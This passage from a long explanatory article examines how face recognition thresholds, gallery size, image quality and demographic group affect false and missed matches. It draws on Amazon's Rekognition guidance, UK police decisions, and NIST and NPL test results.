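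The sheriff's office replied that it had never regarded the results as matches, that investigators made the identification themselves, and that its policy forbade enforcement action based on a lead alone. On this view, the number of wrong faces hardly matters, because C_false is only the time investigators spend looking at them.

Amazon accepted this, although it had just told researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that police looking for persons of interest should use 99%. Its spokesperson told Gizmodo that using less than 99% was not irresponsible. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes another spokesperson praising police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Amazon's documentation allowed lower thresholds where a larger set of candidates would help, such as in searches for missing persons.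 But a source who knew the Washington County system told Gizmodo that deputies used it for cases from theft to homicide.

Shortly afterwards Amazon returned to its stricter position. ITPro's *Amazon outlines regulatory framework for facial recognition* describes its proposal that police should both use a 99% threshold and have a person review the results. When it defended Washington County, Amazon had treated the two as alternatives.

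### What Amazon recommends today

Since June 2020, an Amazon moratorium has barred police from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations. When Computer Weekly asked about the FBI's use of the service, a spokesperson said any suggestion that Amazon had relaxed the moratorium was false.

For everybody else, Amazon leaves the choice to the customer. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a guide to the software as it stood in October 2024, gives example thresholds of 95 for checking identity documents and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos. It advises customers to collect pairs of pictures like their own, label each pair as a match or not, and try different thresholds until they are satisfied. It also warns that a false match and a miss may not be equally serious, which the formula expresses mathematically.

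AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* recommends 99% wherever accuracy is important. Its examples include public safety and a door that checks an employee's badge and face and opens without human review. It gives 80% as enough for personal photo collections. A company checking people's identities will therefore find 95% on one Amazon page and 99% on another. Both figures are only examples, and the company would do better to follow the advice to test on its own pictures.

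The exact threshold matters much less when the pictures are good enough. AWS cites an outside laboratory, iBeta, which tested one-to-one comparisons on sharp, well-lit photographs at a threshold of 95. Even in the worst of six demographic groups, the software missed fewer than 3 in 10,000 genuine pairs and wrongly accepted about 1 in 800,000 pairs of different people. On pictures like these, the scores for genuine pairs barely overlap with the scores for different people, so there is little trade-off between missed matches and false ones. Disputes about thresholds mostly arise over bad pictures and searches through large galleries.

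Wood also thought governments might reasonably specify the confidence levels police should use. Writing "99%" into a law would be a problem because the number comes from Amazon's scale and means something else in another company's product. A vendor could satisfy such a law by adjusting its scale so that more pairs scored above 99, without improving its system.

### British police raise the threshold and lower it again

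Britain's police chiefs tried a higher threshold, but it lasted a month. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes what happened, based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the country's forces. In September 2024 the chiefs learned from NPL's work that the Cognitec software was more likely to suggest wrong people when the probe showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which made these differences much smaller.

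The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match for an officer to review to 3,500. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the order the following month.

The NPCC documents describe the forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The complaint has a serious argument behind it. The Home Office explains that officers treat a database result as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer looks again, and both are supposed to find other evidence before anyone acts. These checks give the police several chances to catch a false match but none to catch a missed one, because the right face never reaches the operator and nobody knows it was there. If the checks work, a miss is much worse than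 a false candidate, and the formula favours a low threshold.

The weak part of the argument is the word "leads". The share of searches that returned somebody fell from 56% to 14%, but both figures include wrong matches as well as right ones. Two invented cases show how much this matters.

In one case, the stricter threshold works about as well as 0.85 did in NPL's test, finding nearly everyone who is in the database and returning almost nobody else. Then only about 14% of the searches had a match to find, and the searches that lost their results had been returning only wrong people. The complaint would be about losing false leads. For this to be true, the old threshold must have returned somebody in about half of all searches for people who weren't in the database, which is worse than NPL measured even at 0.70.

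In the other case, half of the searches are for people in the database, but the pictures are so poor that the stricter threshold finds only 28% of these people, which is again 14% of all searches. If the old threshold found all of these people and gave wrong results in another 6% of searches, the total is again 56%. Six out of every seven searches that lost their results had included the right person, so in this case the forces were right to be alarmed.

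NPL's volunteers were in focus and mostly faced the camera, and stills from shops and doorbells are often worse, so the stricter threshold very likely lost the police some correct matches. They could find out how many by running a month's searches at both thresholds and counting how many of the people returned only at the lower one turned out, on other evidence, to be the person in the picture. The figures that Wilding and Boffey quote don't include such a count, and without it the reversal rested on the number of results rather than on how many were right.

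According to the NPCC documents, forces had also reported no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match, and a force can report only the mistakes it notices. In a statement from the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, APCC (2025), several of the elected officials who oversee police forces accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design".

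Most police searches still return at least one possible match. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them did so. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports these figures in a summary of the inspection. The inspectorate may not have counted in the same way as the NPCC, so the rise from 56% to 74% could mean little, but 74% is far above 14%. The inspectors also found that officers in some cases relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, which is a problem for an argument that depends on those checks.

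### Who knew about the decision

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. It's hard to see how criminals would benefit from knowing whether it was 0.75 or 0.80, so the reason for secrecy is unclear. The secrecy does stop outsiders from looking up the setting in NPL's table and working out how the police weigh a miss against a false match.

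Even the people who oversaw the system learned of the findings late. The Home Office had NPL's first findings in March 2024, but its ministers did not learn of them until that October, according to an answer the policing minister Sarah Jones gave Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). The final report arrived in April 2025, and the government published it that December, after NPL had updated it.

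The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, found out roughly a week before the public did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. The statement addresses disclosure and bias but takes no position on where the threshold should be. The following August, the ICO was pressing the police to follow its recommendations on how they handle data, according to *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026).

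Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The police chiefs seem to have thought so about the Cognitec software. The Home Office responded by buying different software, which it says the police can use at settings where performance doesn't vary significantly between groups. If that holds up on real police images, it's a better solution than either threshold, because the police would get fewer wrong candidates for the same number of right ones. Somebody will still have to choose a threshold for the new software. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised an independent watchdog for police use of such technology.

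### One wrong alert in a thousand

The College of Policing, which writes professional guidance for forces in England and Wales, expects that in most situations live cameras will produce no more than one false alert for every 1,000 people who pass. Its *Key performance metrics* (2022) bases this limit on operational experience and leaves the final decision on what is acceptable to the senior responsible officer.

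This limits errors rather than scores, so it avoids the problem with Wood's suggestion. If a force changes its software, it can look for the threshold that keeps false alerts below one in 1,000 with the new product. To measure missed matches, the force adds some of its own staff to a special watchlist, has them walk past the camera, and counts how often the system recognises them. The College warns forces not to focus too much on raising that rate, since this could produce more false alerts than they can manage.

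A false alert rate of 1 in 1,000 allows a lot of mistakes on a busy street. If 100,000 people pass the camera, a system that only just meets the expectation wrongly flags 100 of them. If 20 people are on the watchlist and the system finds 18, roughly 85% of alerts are wrong. Live systems can do much better, and one that NPL tested wrongly flagged only 1 in 5,700 unlisted people. The expectation therefore works better as a maximum than as a target, and a force with good software has no reason to come close to it.

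It also leaves an officer whose force wants the arrests to weigh the harms, while the people who might be stopped by mistake have no say. The public can at least hold that officer to a published figure, but for searches of the Police National Database it has no threshold or limit on false positives to hold anyone to.

A force that meets the limit one month may not meet it the next, even if nobody changes the threshold. The College notes that the number of false alerts depends heavily on how many people walk past the camera and, to a lesser extent, on how many faces are on the watchlist.

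## How does the number of enrolled people change accuracy?

Every extra person in a gallery is another chance for a false match, so with most software false matches rise in proportion to the number of people enrolled. Missed matches rise much more slowly, unless somebody raises the threshold to limit false matches. A police force can therefore reduce false alerts by shortening its watchlist, but the remaining alerts may be no more reliable.

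### One in a million, a million times

Suppose a system has a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, and someone searches it for a person who isn't in the gallery. The search returns nobody only if every comparison scores below the threshold. For a single comparison, the chance of that is 1 − FMR. If the gallery holds N references and the comparisons are independent of one another, the chance that all of them stay below the threshold is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. Otherwise the search returns at least one wrong person, so

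FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula along with a shortcut, FPIR ≈ N × FMR, which is accurate as long as the answer is far below 1. With an FMR of one in a million, the results are:

| References enrolled (N) | Searches for absent people that return somebody (FPIR) | Wrong candidates per search, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
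| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% | 12 |

At a million references, the shortcut would give a 100% chance of at least one wrong candidate instead of 63%. A search returns one wrong candidate on average, but some searches return two or three, and 37% return none.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, applies the shortcut to a casino that keeps a list of 500 known cheats. With the same false match rate, each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance (500 in 1,000,000) of setting off an alert. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino gets about five false alerts. With 5,000 cheats on the list, it would get about 50.

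Each visitor here is compared with everyone on the list, and one comparison in a million goes wrong, so doubling either the number of visitors or the length of the list doubles the number of errors. The College of Policing's view that the crowd matters more than the list therefore understates the list's effect for most software, although crowds probably do vary more than watchlists from day to day.

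Very large galleries need extremely strict thresholds. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which is enough for a phone with one owner, but a search of 12 million people at that rate would return about 12 strangers. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes searches of a gallery of 26.1 million photographs of 12 million people. The software needed a false match rate of about one in 10 billion to limit false matches to one in 400 searches for people who weren't in the gallery.

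### What the formula leaves out

All the comparisons in a search use the same probe, so they are never fully independent. For example, a very small or blurred face may score high against many strangers. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (Friedman, Stern and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2010 theoretical analysis that assumed independence and matched real results poorly. Sorting the images by quality in that analysis made the match much better.

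Suppose the false match rate averages one in a million, but the errors cluster, so that nine probes in ten never produce a false match and the remaining tenth produce them at a rate of ten in a million. In a gallery of a million, only about 10% of searches for people who aren't enrolled would return anyone, instead of the 63% the formula gives. Each of those searches would return about ten wrong people, so the average across all searches would still be one. The formula therefore overstates how many searches go wrong, and it doesn't show how many wrong people each of those searches returns.

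Relatives make false matches more common than test results suggest. Testers usually measure the false match rate on unrelated people, but a gallery that covers much of a country also contains siblings, including twins, of the people being searched for. NIST estimated that its collection of 12.3 million people included hundreds of thousands of twins, assuming that twins are arrested about as often as anyone else.

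Some software doesn't follow the formula. According to NIST, most search algorithms compare the probe with each reference in turn, but a significant minority do not. Some of these keep the highest scores between strangers from rising as the gallery grows, so the FPIR stays roughly constant. This may well also lower the scores of some weak true matches. A buyer can find out only by running searches at several gallery sizes and counting both false positives and missed matches.

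### Why the best stranger keeps improving

The tallest man in a crowd of 10,000 is usually taller than the tallest man in a crowd of ten, even if the average height is the same. Scores between strangers work the same way. On the plot with two hills, a larger gallery draws more scores from the non-mated hill without moving it, so the highest of those scores tends to lie further to the right. The score of the true match stays the same because it depends only on the two pictures of that person. Friedman and colleagues confirmed that error rates for single pairs did not change systematically with gallery size, both for up to 100,000 simulated people and for a collection of about 13,000 real faces.

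Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, measured how the most similar stranger's score changes with gallery size. They took photographs of eight men from a collection of American booking photographs and searched for each man in galleries from which they had removed him. The most similar stranger had an average cosine similarity of 0.181 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.249 with 5,000 images and 0.406 with about 24,000.

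With only eight men, the rise in the score as the gallery grew from 500 to 5,000 could be chance. The second rise is surprisingly large, more than twice the first, although the gallery grew less than fivefold. The researchers had to take the largest gallery from a later release of the collection, which may explain part of the jump. The score rises with gallery size, as the theory predicts, but extrapolating the size of the effect from these three numbers would not be safe.

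Police galleries are far larger than 24,000. Argueta and colleagues mention one search of 49 million photographs, which led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan, and systems that hold more than 70 billion images. Even at one false match in 10 billion comparisons, a search of 70 billion images would return about seven wrong ones on average. (Several might show the same person, because a collection that size must contain many people more than once.)

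The total number enrolled can also be a misleading guide to accuracy. Most strangers who resemble a man are other men of similar age and background, so doubling the number of men in the gallery makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women. A detective who excludes all the women's photographs before searching for a man may halve the gallery, but removes few of the likely false matches. However, NIST warns that false matches between groups are not negligible, and found a fair number between males and females aged 12 to 20. For fingerprints and irises, specialists generally think that false matches are about equally likely between any two people, so each person added to the gallery affects accuracy about equally.

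### How many more people the software misses

In a larger gallery, a stranger is also more likely to rank above the right person on the candidate list. Even the highest-scoring stranger in a large gallery scores below most true matches, so this happens only when the true match has a weak score, usually because one of the photographs is old or poor.

Enrolling more people reduces accuracy only slightly. In a NIST test described in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 30% more accurate now than in 2010*, a tenfold increase in enrolled images, from 160,000 to 1.6 million, multiplied the error rate by only about 1.2. In NIST's 2019 results, the best algorithm, from NEC, failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of searches among 640,000 people and 0.31% among 12 million. For the more accurate algorithms, the miss rate grew roughly as the number of people enrolled to the power 0.06.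 By that formula, the 18.75-fold increase from 640,000 to 12 million people multiplies the miss rate by about 1.19, which matches the rise from 0.26% to 0.31%.

Better software makes much more difference than a smaller gallery. In an older NIST test, the most accurate algorithm ranked the right person first in about 92% of searches among 1.6 million criminal records. By the 2019 report, NEC's software did so in 99.7% of searches among 12 million. Extra photographs of people already enrolled can also help. When NIST added everyone's older photographs to the most recent ones, the NEC algorithm's gallery grew from 12 million images to 26.1 million, but the share of searches that failed to rank the right person first fell from 0.31% to 0.14%.

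All these figures assume that a person looks at the top candidate, however low its score. The size of the gallery matters much more if the software has to decide whether anyone matches. As the gallery grows, the best strangers' scores rise, so the operator has to raise the threshold to keep the FPIR constant, and true matches with weak scores then fall below it. With 12 million people enrolled and false positives limited to one search in 1,000, NEC's best algorithm in the 2019 results missed the match in 5.8% of searches for people who were in the gallery.

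How much this raises the miss rate depends on how much information the system has about each person. NIST's iris results from May 2026 include an algorithm tested with 500,000 people enrolled. When it used both eyes, reducing the FPIR from one in 100 to one in 1,000 raised the miss rate only from 0.51% to 0.61%. With one eye, the same change raised it from 1.2% to 11.3%. By the shortcut, a gallery ten times as large needs the same tenfold cut in the false match rate to keep its FPIR unchanged. A one-eye system would therefore probably miss around 11% of people if it grew to five million enrolled and still allowed one false positive in 100 searches.

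Fingerprint recognition is also accurate when many people are enrolled. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports that Idemia's software missed three in 10,000 people among 1.6 million images, with false positives in no more than one search in 1,000. Friedman and colleagues found that offsetting each tenfold increase in gallery size takes about the same amount of extra information, which a second eye or another finger can supply. A single photograph of a face has no equivalent addition, so developers have to extract more information from the same picture.

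Accuracy has since improved a good deal. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for an NEC algorithm with false positives held to a set rate, so the 5.8% is probably well out of date. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, the largest of which used a gallery of 12 million people, but a ranking doesn't show how many people the winner missed.

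Grother also tested current software by putting a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and using ten algorithms to search for it with other photos of himself. They ranked the portrait first with a high score even when the search photo showed him in full profile or with his head tilted 55 degrees. But for one photo the portrait was not among the first 50 candidates, and for another only one algorithm found it, in 15th place. Photos of one man can't give an error rate, but these results suggest that a bad photo is now a bigger obstacle than a gallery of 12 million people.

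### A watchlist at three sizes

The clearest figures for live cameras come from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL)'s March 2026 test of Corsight Apollo 4. The test reused video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, when 401 volunteers walked past the cameras among the public. Most volunteers did so ten times. NPL compared faces in the video with about 180,000 custody photographs of about 116,000 people. As in the Cognitec test, the testers included the volunteers' own photographs when they counted correct matches and removed them when they counted false ones.

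NPL then estimated the false alert rates for shorter lists, which are closer to what police use. The last three columns of this table give the approximate number of false alerts for every 100,000 unlisted people who pass:

| Threshold | Listed people found (TPIR) | With 180,000 images | With 18,000 images | With 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1,200 | 120 | 12 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 520 | 52 | 5 |
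| 55 | 89.3% | 170 | 17 | 2 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 50 | 5 | under 1 |
| 63 | 83.1% | none seen | under 5 | under 1 |

At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, shrinking the list from 18,000 images to 1,800 cuts false alerts from 1 in 5,700 unlisted passers-by to 1 in 57,000. The software still finds 89% of the listed people.

Only the figures for 180,000 images are measurements. NPL calculated the others by dividing the false alert rate by 10 or 100, as the shortcut allows, and assuming that the TPIR stays the same. That assumption is fairly safe because, at threshold 55, a stranger on the list can displace a true match only by also scoring above 55, which happened in 0.17% of walks even with the longest list.

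The false alert rates are much less certain. The seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from only three people, in nearly 4,000 walks. NPL gives the 0.17% rate a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be twice as high or half as high. The estimates for shorter lists are based on this rate, so they are uncertain too. The seven alerts also show the clustering that the formula ignores. Someone who resembles a person on the list is likely to set off another false alert on the next walk, while most people never set off any.

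A force that wants a longer list without more false alerts has to raise the threshold. In the test, each 3.5-point increase roughly halved the false alerts. A tenfold increase in list length is about 3.3 doublings, so a list ten times as long needs a threshold about 12 points higher (3.3 × 3.5).

Suppose a force uses 1,800 images at threshold 45. It gets about 12 false alerts per 100,000 unlisted passers-by and misses 6.2% of the listed people who walk past. To keep the same rate of false alerts with 18,000 images, it would need to raise the threshold to about 57. Interpolating between the rows for 55 and 60 gives a miss rate of about 12% at that threshold, nearly double the original rate.

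The next tenfold increase in enrolled people would lower the TPIR by more. Raising the threshold from 57 to about 69 would take the force beyond the end of the table, and at 63 the software already misses 16.9% of the people it should identify. The TPIR falls by 4.5 percentage points between thresholds of 45 and 55, and by 6.2 points over the smaller rise from 55 to 63. A force can also add names without changing the threshold, but it then accepts more false alerts, even if nobody consciously decided to.

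### Shortening the list

On the busy street in the earlier base-rate example, 100,000 people passed the camera, 20 of them were on a list of 18,000, and about half the alerts were wrong. The force could cut the list to 1,800, but the result depends on which names it removes:

| Watchlist | Listed people who pass | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
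| 18,000 images | 20 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 50% |
| 1,800, picked at random | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 1,800, keeping 10 of the 20 | 10 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 1,800, keeping all 20 | 20 | 17.8 | 1.8 | 91% |

Cutting the list to a tenth of its size at random removes nine-tenths of both the false and the true alerts. The force wrongly flags about two people instead of 17 or 18, which benefits those it no longer flags, but each alert is no more likely to be correct. The share of correct alerts rises only if the people left on the list are more likely to pass the camera than those removed. One person in 900 on the original list walked past, compared with one in 90 on the shortest list that keeps all 20 who did.

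Police could start by removing people who are in prison, people whose cases have closed, and people with no known connection to the area. They will sometimes guess wrong, but in the third row, a list that loses half the people it should have kept still gives much more reliable alerts than a random one. The last row is a limit that no force will reach, because it would require knowing in advance exactly which 20 people will walk past.

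The same choice arises when a detective searches for a face from a still image. Suppose a local gallery of 10,000 people contains the person in 30% of cases, and a national gallery of a million contains them in 60%. Suppose also that the software finds 95% of the people who are there, with a false match rate of one in a million comparisons. Over 1,000 searches, the local gallery produces 285 correct matches and about 10 false ones, while the national gallery produces 570 correct matches and about 1,000 false ones. Any small gallery avoids most false matches partly by leaving out people who might be the right match. A detective who gets no result can't tell whether the person is innocent, unknown to the police, or on file in the next county.

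Without a threshold, a search of even a small gallery always returns somebody. The nearest candidate will usually be a poorer likeness than one from a large gallery, so a careful reviewer has a better chance of rejecting it. Witnesses may too, since Argueta and colleagues found them more likely to pick out a wrong man when he came from the largest gallery. But a wrong candidate from a local gallery probably lives nearby, so distance would not count in that person's favour, as 300 miles did in Robert Dillon's.

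### Offices and families

Recognition at an office door is close to a closed-set search, like the one on the cruise ship, because almost everyone who walks up to the door is enrolled. NIST says such systems use a high threshold, and that a person steps in only rarely, to help someone the software failed to recognise or to catch an impostor.

A door that uses face recognition to admit employees still needs a threshold because couriers, former employees and burglars may also come to it. Without one, the software would match each of them to the employee they most resemble and open the door. With 200 employees and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a stranger has about a 1 in 500 chance of getting in. If people must also show a badge, the software compares the face only with the badge holder's reference, so a stranger with a stolen badge has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

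Employees can also resemble one another. Two hundred people make 19,900 pairs, so at the same false match rate there is about a 20% chance that some pair of colleagues will match. Two thousand people make almost two million pairs, about a hundred times as many, and about 20 of those pairs would match. Usually this does no harm, because each person's own reference scores higher still. It matters when only one of the two may enter a particular room, such as the server room. That room's gallery contains only the one who is allowed in, so the software may repeatedly admit the other.

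A household has the smallest gallery, but the formula is least accurate there because the false match rate applies to strangers, and family members are related. With four people enrolled and a false match rate of one in a million, the formula gives a four-in-a-million chance of an error. Apple warns that false matches with Face ID are more likely for twins, for siblings who look alike, and for children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. In the United States, about 0.7% of people are an identical twin and 2.4% are a fraternal twin, according to Grother.

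A stricter threshold helps little when photos of two sisters get almost the same score as two photos of one sister. Grother lists twins and siblings, along with people the viewer knows well, among the cases where humans may do better than software. If a doorbell camera can't distinguish between two daughters, it can send the picture to a parent, who usually can.

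## Why does one threshold not suit every image and every group?

Scores depend on the quality of the picture and on whose face is in it. With the same threshold, a system can find nearly everyone in sharp photographs and miss almost everyone in blurred ones, because blur lowers the score for the correct match. Some software also gives pairs of different people higher scores in some groups than in others, so a single threshold produces more false matches in the groups with higher scores.

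### What blur does to a good threshold

In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) degraded good mugshots by known amounts. Their collection contained photographs of 12,926 Black men, and they used the latest photographs of 2,123 of these men as probes. They searched for each of the 2,123 twice, once with his older photographs in the gallery and once without.

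They also blurred the probes, or shrank them to 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels and enlarged them again. At the smallest size, the eyes are about five pixels apart, compared with about 200 in the pictures that NPL used to test the Cognitec software. Four levels of quality and nine galleries gave 36 combinations. For the recognition software, the researchers trained ten versions of AdaFace, a network that works relatively well on poor pictures, each from a different random starting point.

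They first used good pictures to set a threshold of 0.495, at which the software made both kinds of error equally often. They then found the threshold that balanced the errors for each of the other combinations. The table shows the results for the gallery they used to set the first threshold. Each cell gives the share of enrolled men accepted, then the share of unenrolled men accepted.

| Probe | Threshold kept at 0.495 | Best threshold for that quality | All ten versions name the same man |
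|---|---|---|---|
| Good mugshot | 99.8% / 0.2% | 99.8% / 0.2% (at 0.495) | 100% / 6.1% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% / 0% | 89.5% / 10.8% (at 0.373) | 84.2% / 3.3% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% / 0% | 64.4% / 34.9% (at 0.322) | 33.0% / 1.6% |

At the fixed threshold, the software recognised between 0.6% and 1.7% of enrolled men in the worst pictures, depending on the gallery. It accepted almost nobody else, so the blur made the software useless but created little risk of misidentification. A detective would get an empty candidate list and might wrongly conclude that the man pictured had no record.

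The best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519 across the 36 combinations, and almost all of that variation came from image quality. The best threshold was at least 0.455 for good pictures and at most 0.333 for the worst ones.

But lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. On the worst pictures, even the best threshold wrongly accepted about a third of the men who weren't enrolled and rejected about a third of those who were. The two groups' scores overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well.

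### Asking ten matchers instead of one

The last column of the table shows an alternative to a threshold, in which the software accepts a match only if all ten versions rank the same person first. An enrolled man's own photograph should come first in every version, but if he isn't enrolled, different versions tend to rank different lookalikes first. On good pictures of a man who wasn't enrolled, the ten versions ranked about four different people first on average.

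On the worst pictures, this rule wrongly accepted 2% to 3% of the men who weren't enrolled, compared with 28% to 38% for the best threshold. When it accepted an enrolled man, it identified him correctly 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the best threshold. But it missed 54% to 72% of enrolled men.

Those percentages leave out men who weren't enrolled, so they overstate how much a detective could trust a match. If half of all searches are for enrolled people, the bottom row of the table implies that about 93% of the matches accepted by the ten versions are right, compared with roughly half of those accepted by the threshold. If one search in ten is for an enrolled person, the shares fall to about two-thirds and one-eighth.

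On good pictures, the threshold works much better than the rule based on agreement among the ten versions. The rule wrongly accepted 6% to 8% of the men who weren't enrolled, while the best threshold accepted 0.5% or fewer. A police force that used the rule for every search would therefore get more false matches from its best photographs than it would with the best threshold.

Pangelinan and colleagues present the lack of a threshold as the method's main advantage, but someone still has to decide how many versions must agree, and adding versions has much the same effect as raising a threshold. In the gallery with one photograph of each man, two versions agreed on 52% of enrolled men in the worst pictures, and wrongly agreed on 25% of men who were not enrolled. With ten versions, the figures fell to 28% and 2%.

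The experiment has other limits too. Each spoiled picture had one artificial fault, whereas a real still may be dark, blurred and taken from above. The ten versions shared a design and training data, all the faces belonged to Black men, and the largest gallery held about 13,000 people. A gallery of millions might contain a lookalike so close that all ten versions choose him, and their agreement would make the false match look more convincing. The tests showed no sign of this, but their galleries were far smaller. On good pictures, wrong acceptances fell from 8.3% to 6.1% as the gallery grew from 2,500 to 12,500 men.

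### Using a person's other photographs

Police often have several photographs of the same person, which can help check a match. Suppose a search ranks a photograph of Pat first, and the gallery holds three more of Pat. If the probe shows Pat, the other three should also rank near the top. If the first photograph matched only because of a similar beard or expression, the others may be hundreds of places down the list.

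In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise these patterns from the ranks of three additional photographs. In tests on Black men, it correctly judged whether the person was enrolled in 97.7% of searches with good mugshots and 93.3% with probes shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. A threshold was right in 71% to 72% of searches.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage. The researchers set the threshold to allow only one false positive in 10,000 searches, so nearly all its errors should have been missed matches. Pangelinan's balanced threshold was right in 99.8% of searches with good mugshots from a version of the same collection. A stronger alternative in the 2025 paper, which combined each person's photographs into a single score, was right in 87% to 94% of searches and was slightly more accurate than the new method on the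 shrunken pictures.

The method also needs more than one photograph of the person ranked first. NPL's gallery had about 180,000 photographs of about 116,000 people, so at least two in five people must have had only one. Bhatta and colleagues also trained a separate network for each demographic group and each type of image damage, so somebody would have to classify the picture by group and damage before choosing a network. The need to classify pictures first is also the main difficulty with separate thresholds.

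### Which groups get the false matches

The Cognitec test used good pictures throughout, but false matches still varied greatly between groups. This table gives the false positive rate (FPIR) for each group, according to NPL:

| Person in the probe | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
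| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |

The average for Black people combines very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, Black men had a far lower false positive rate than Asian men, whose rate was 5.3%. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduced the ratio between the false positive rates for Black and White people, but many more Black people got a false match. The rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for White people at 0.80 and only about four times at 0.70, while the difference between the two rates rose from about 55 false positives per 1,000 searches to nearly 400.

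Wilding and Boffey reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That matches the rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80, but the standard error of the lower rate is as large as the rate itself, so the true ratio could be a third as large or much larger. There is much less doubt that a gap exists, since NPL found the differences between ethnic groups highly significant.

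At a threshold of 0.80, the software missed about 1% of each group. At 0.90 it produced no false positives in any group, but it missed 17% of Black men, 10% of Black women, 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people. Raising the threshold to protect Black women from false matches can therefore leave more crimes unsolved when the suspect is a Black man.

A wrong candidate usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe. NPL estimated the makeup of top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70 if the mix of probes followed arrest figures. White men made up 69% of the arrests but 29% of the wrong candidates, while Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of the wrong candidates. If every group supplied the same number of probes, Black women's share of the wrong candidates would be 37%, so each group's share depends heavily on whom the police search for.

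The mix of people in the gallery also matters. NPL deliberately used a gallery unlike the real one, with about 30,000 photographs from each of six combinations of ethnicity and sex. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs, according to the Home Office. If those followed the arrest figures, they would include roughly 13 million of White men and 190,000 of Black women. White men would then have over 400 times as many possible lookalikes as in the test, and Black women about six times as many. Unless the software corrects for gallery size, false positives would be more common for everyone than in the test, but the ratio between the groups' rates could be much smaller. Measuring that ratio would require a test with a gallery like the real one.

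### Fair with one watchlist, unfair with another

For live cameras, a system can pass a fairness test at one watchlist size and fail it at another. In its Corsight test, the National Physical Laboratory called the software fair if differences between groups were not statistically significant, or were too small to matter in practice. For false alerts, it judged the second condition by the College of Policing's limit of one in 1,000. Black women had the highest false alert rate, so the verdict depended on them:

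| Threshold | Watchlist of 18,000 images | Watchlist of 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | Fair: no false alerts seen | Fair: no false alerts seen |
| 55 | Fair: differences not significant | Fair: differences not significant |
| 50 | Unfair: 1 in 375 Black women | Fair: 1 in 3,700 |
| 45 | Unfair: 1 in 200 | Fair: 1 in 2,000 |
| 40 | Unfair: 1 in 98 | Unfair: 1 in 970 |

NPL estimated the rates for shorter lists by dividing every group's rate by the same factor, so the ratio between groups stays the same. At threshold 45, Black women had about 40 times as many false alerts as White people, however long the list. The shorter list passes because false alerts become rare even for Black women.

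That standard is reasonable if what matters is a person's chance of being stopped by mistake. Someone who thinks the police should not expose one group to many times the risk of another would reject it. The limit also means that a tiny difference can change the result. At threshold 40, the shorter list fails because its estimated rate is 0.103% and the limit is 0.1%, although the estimate has a standard error of 0.023 percentage points.

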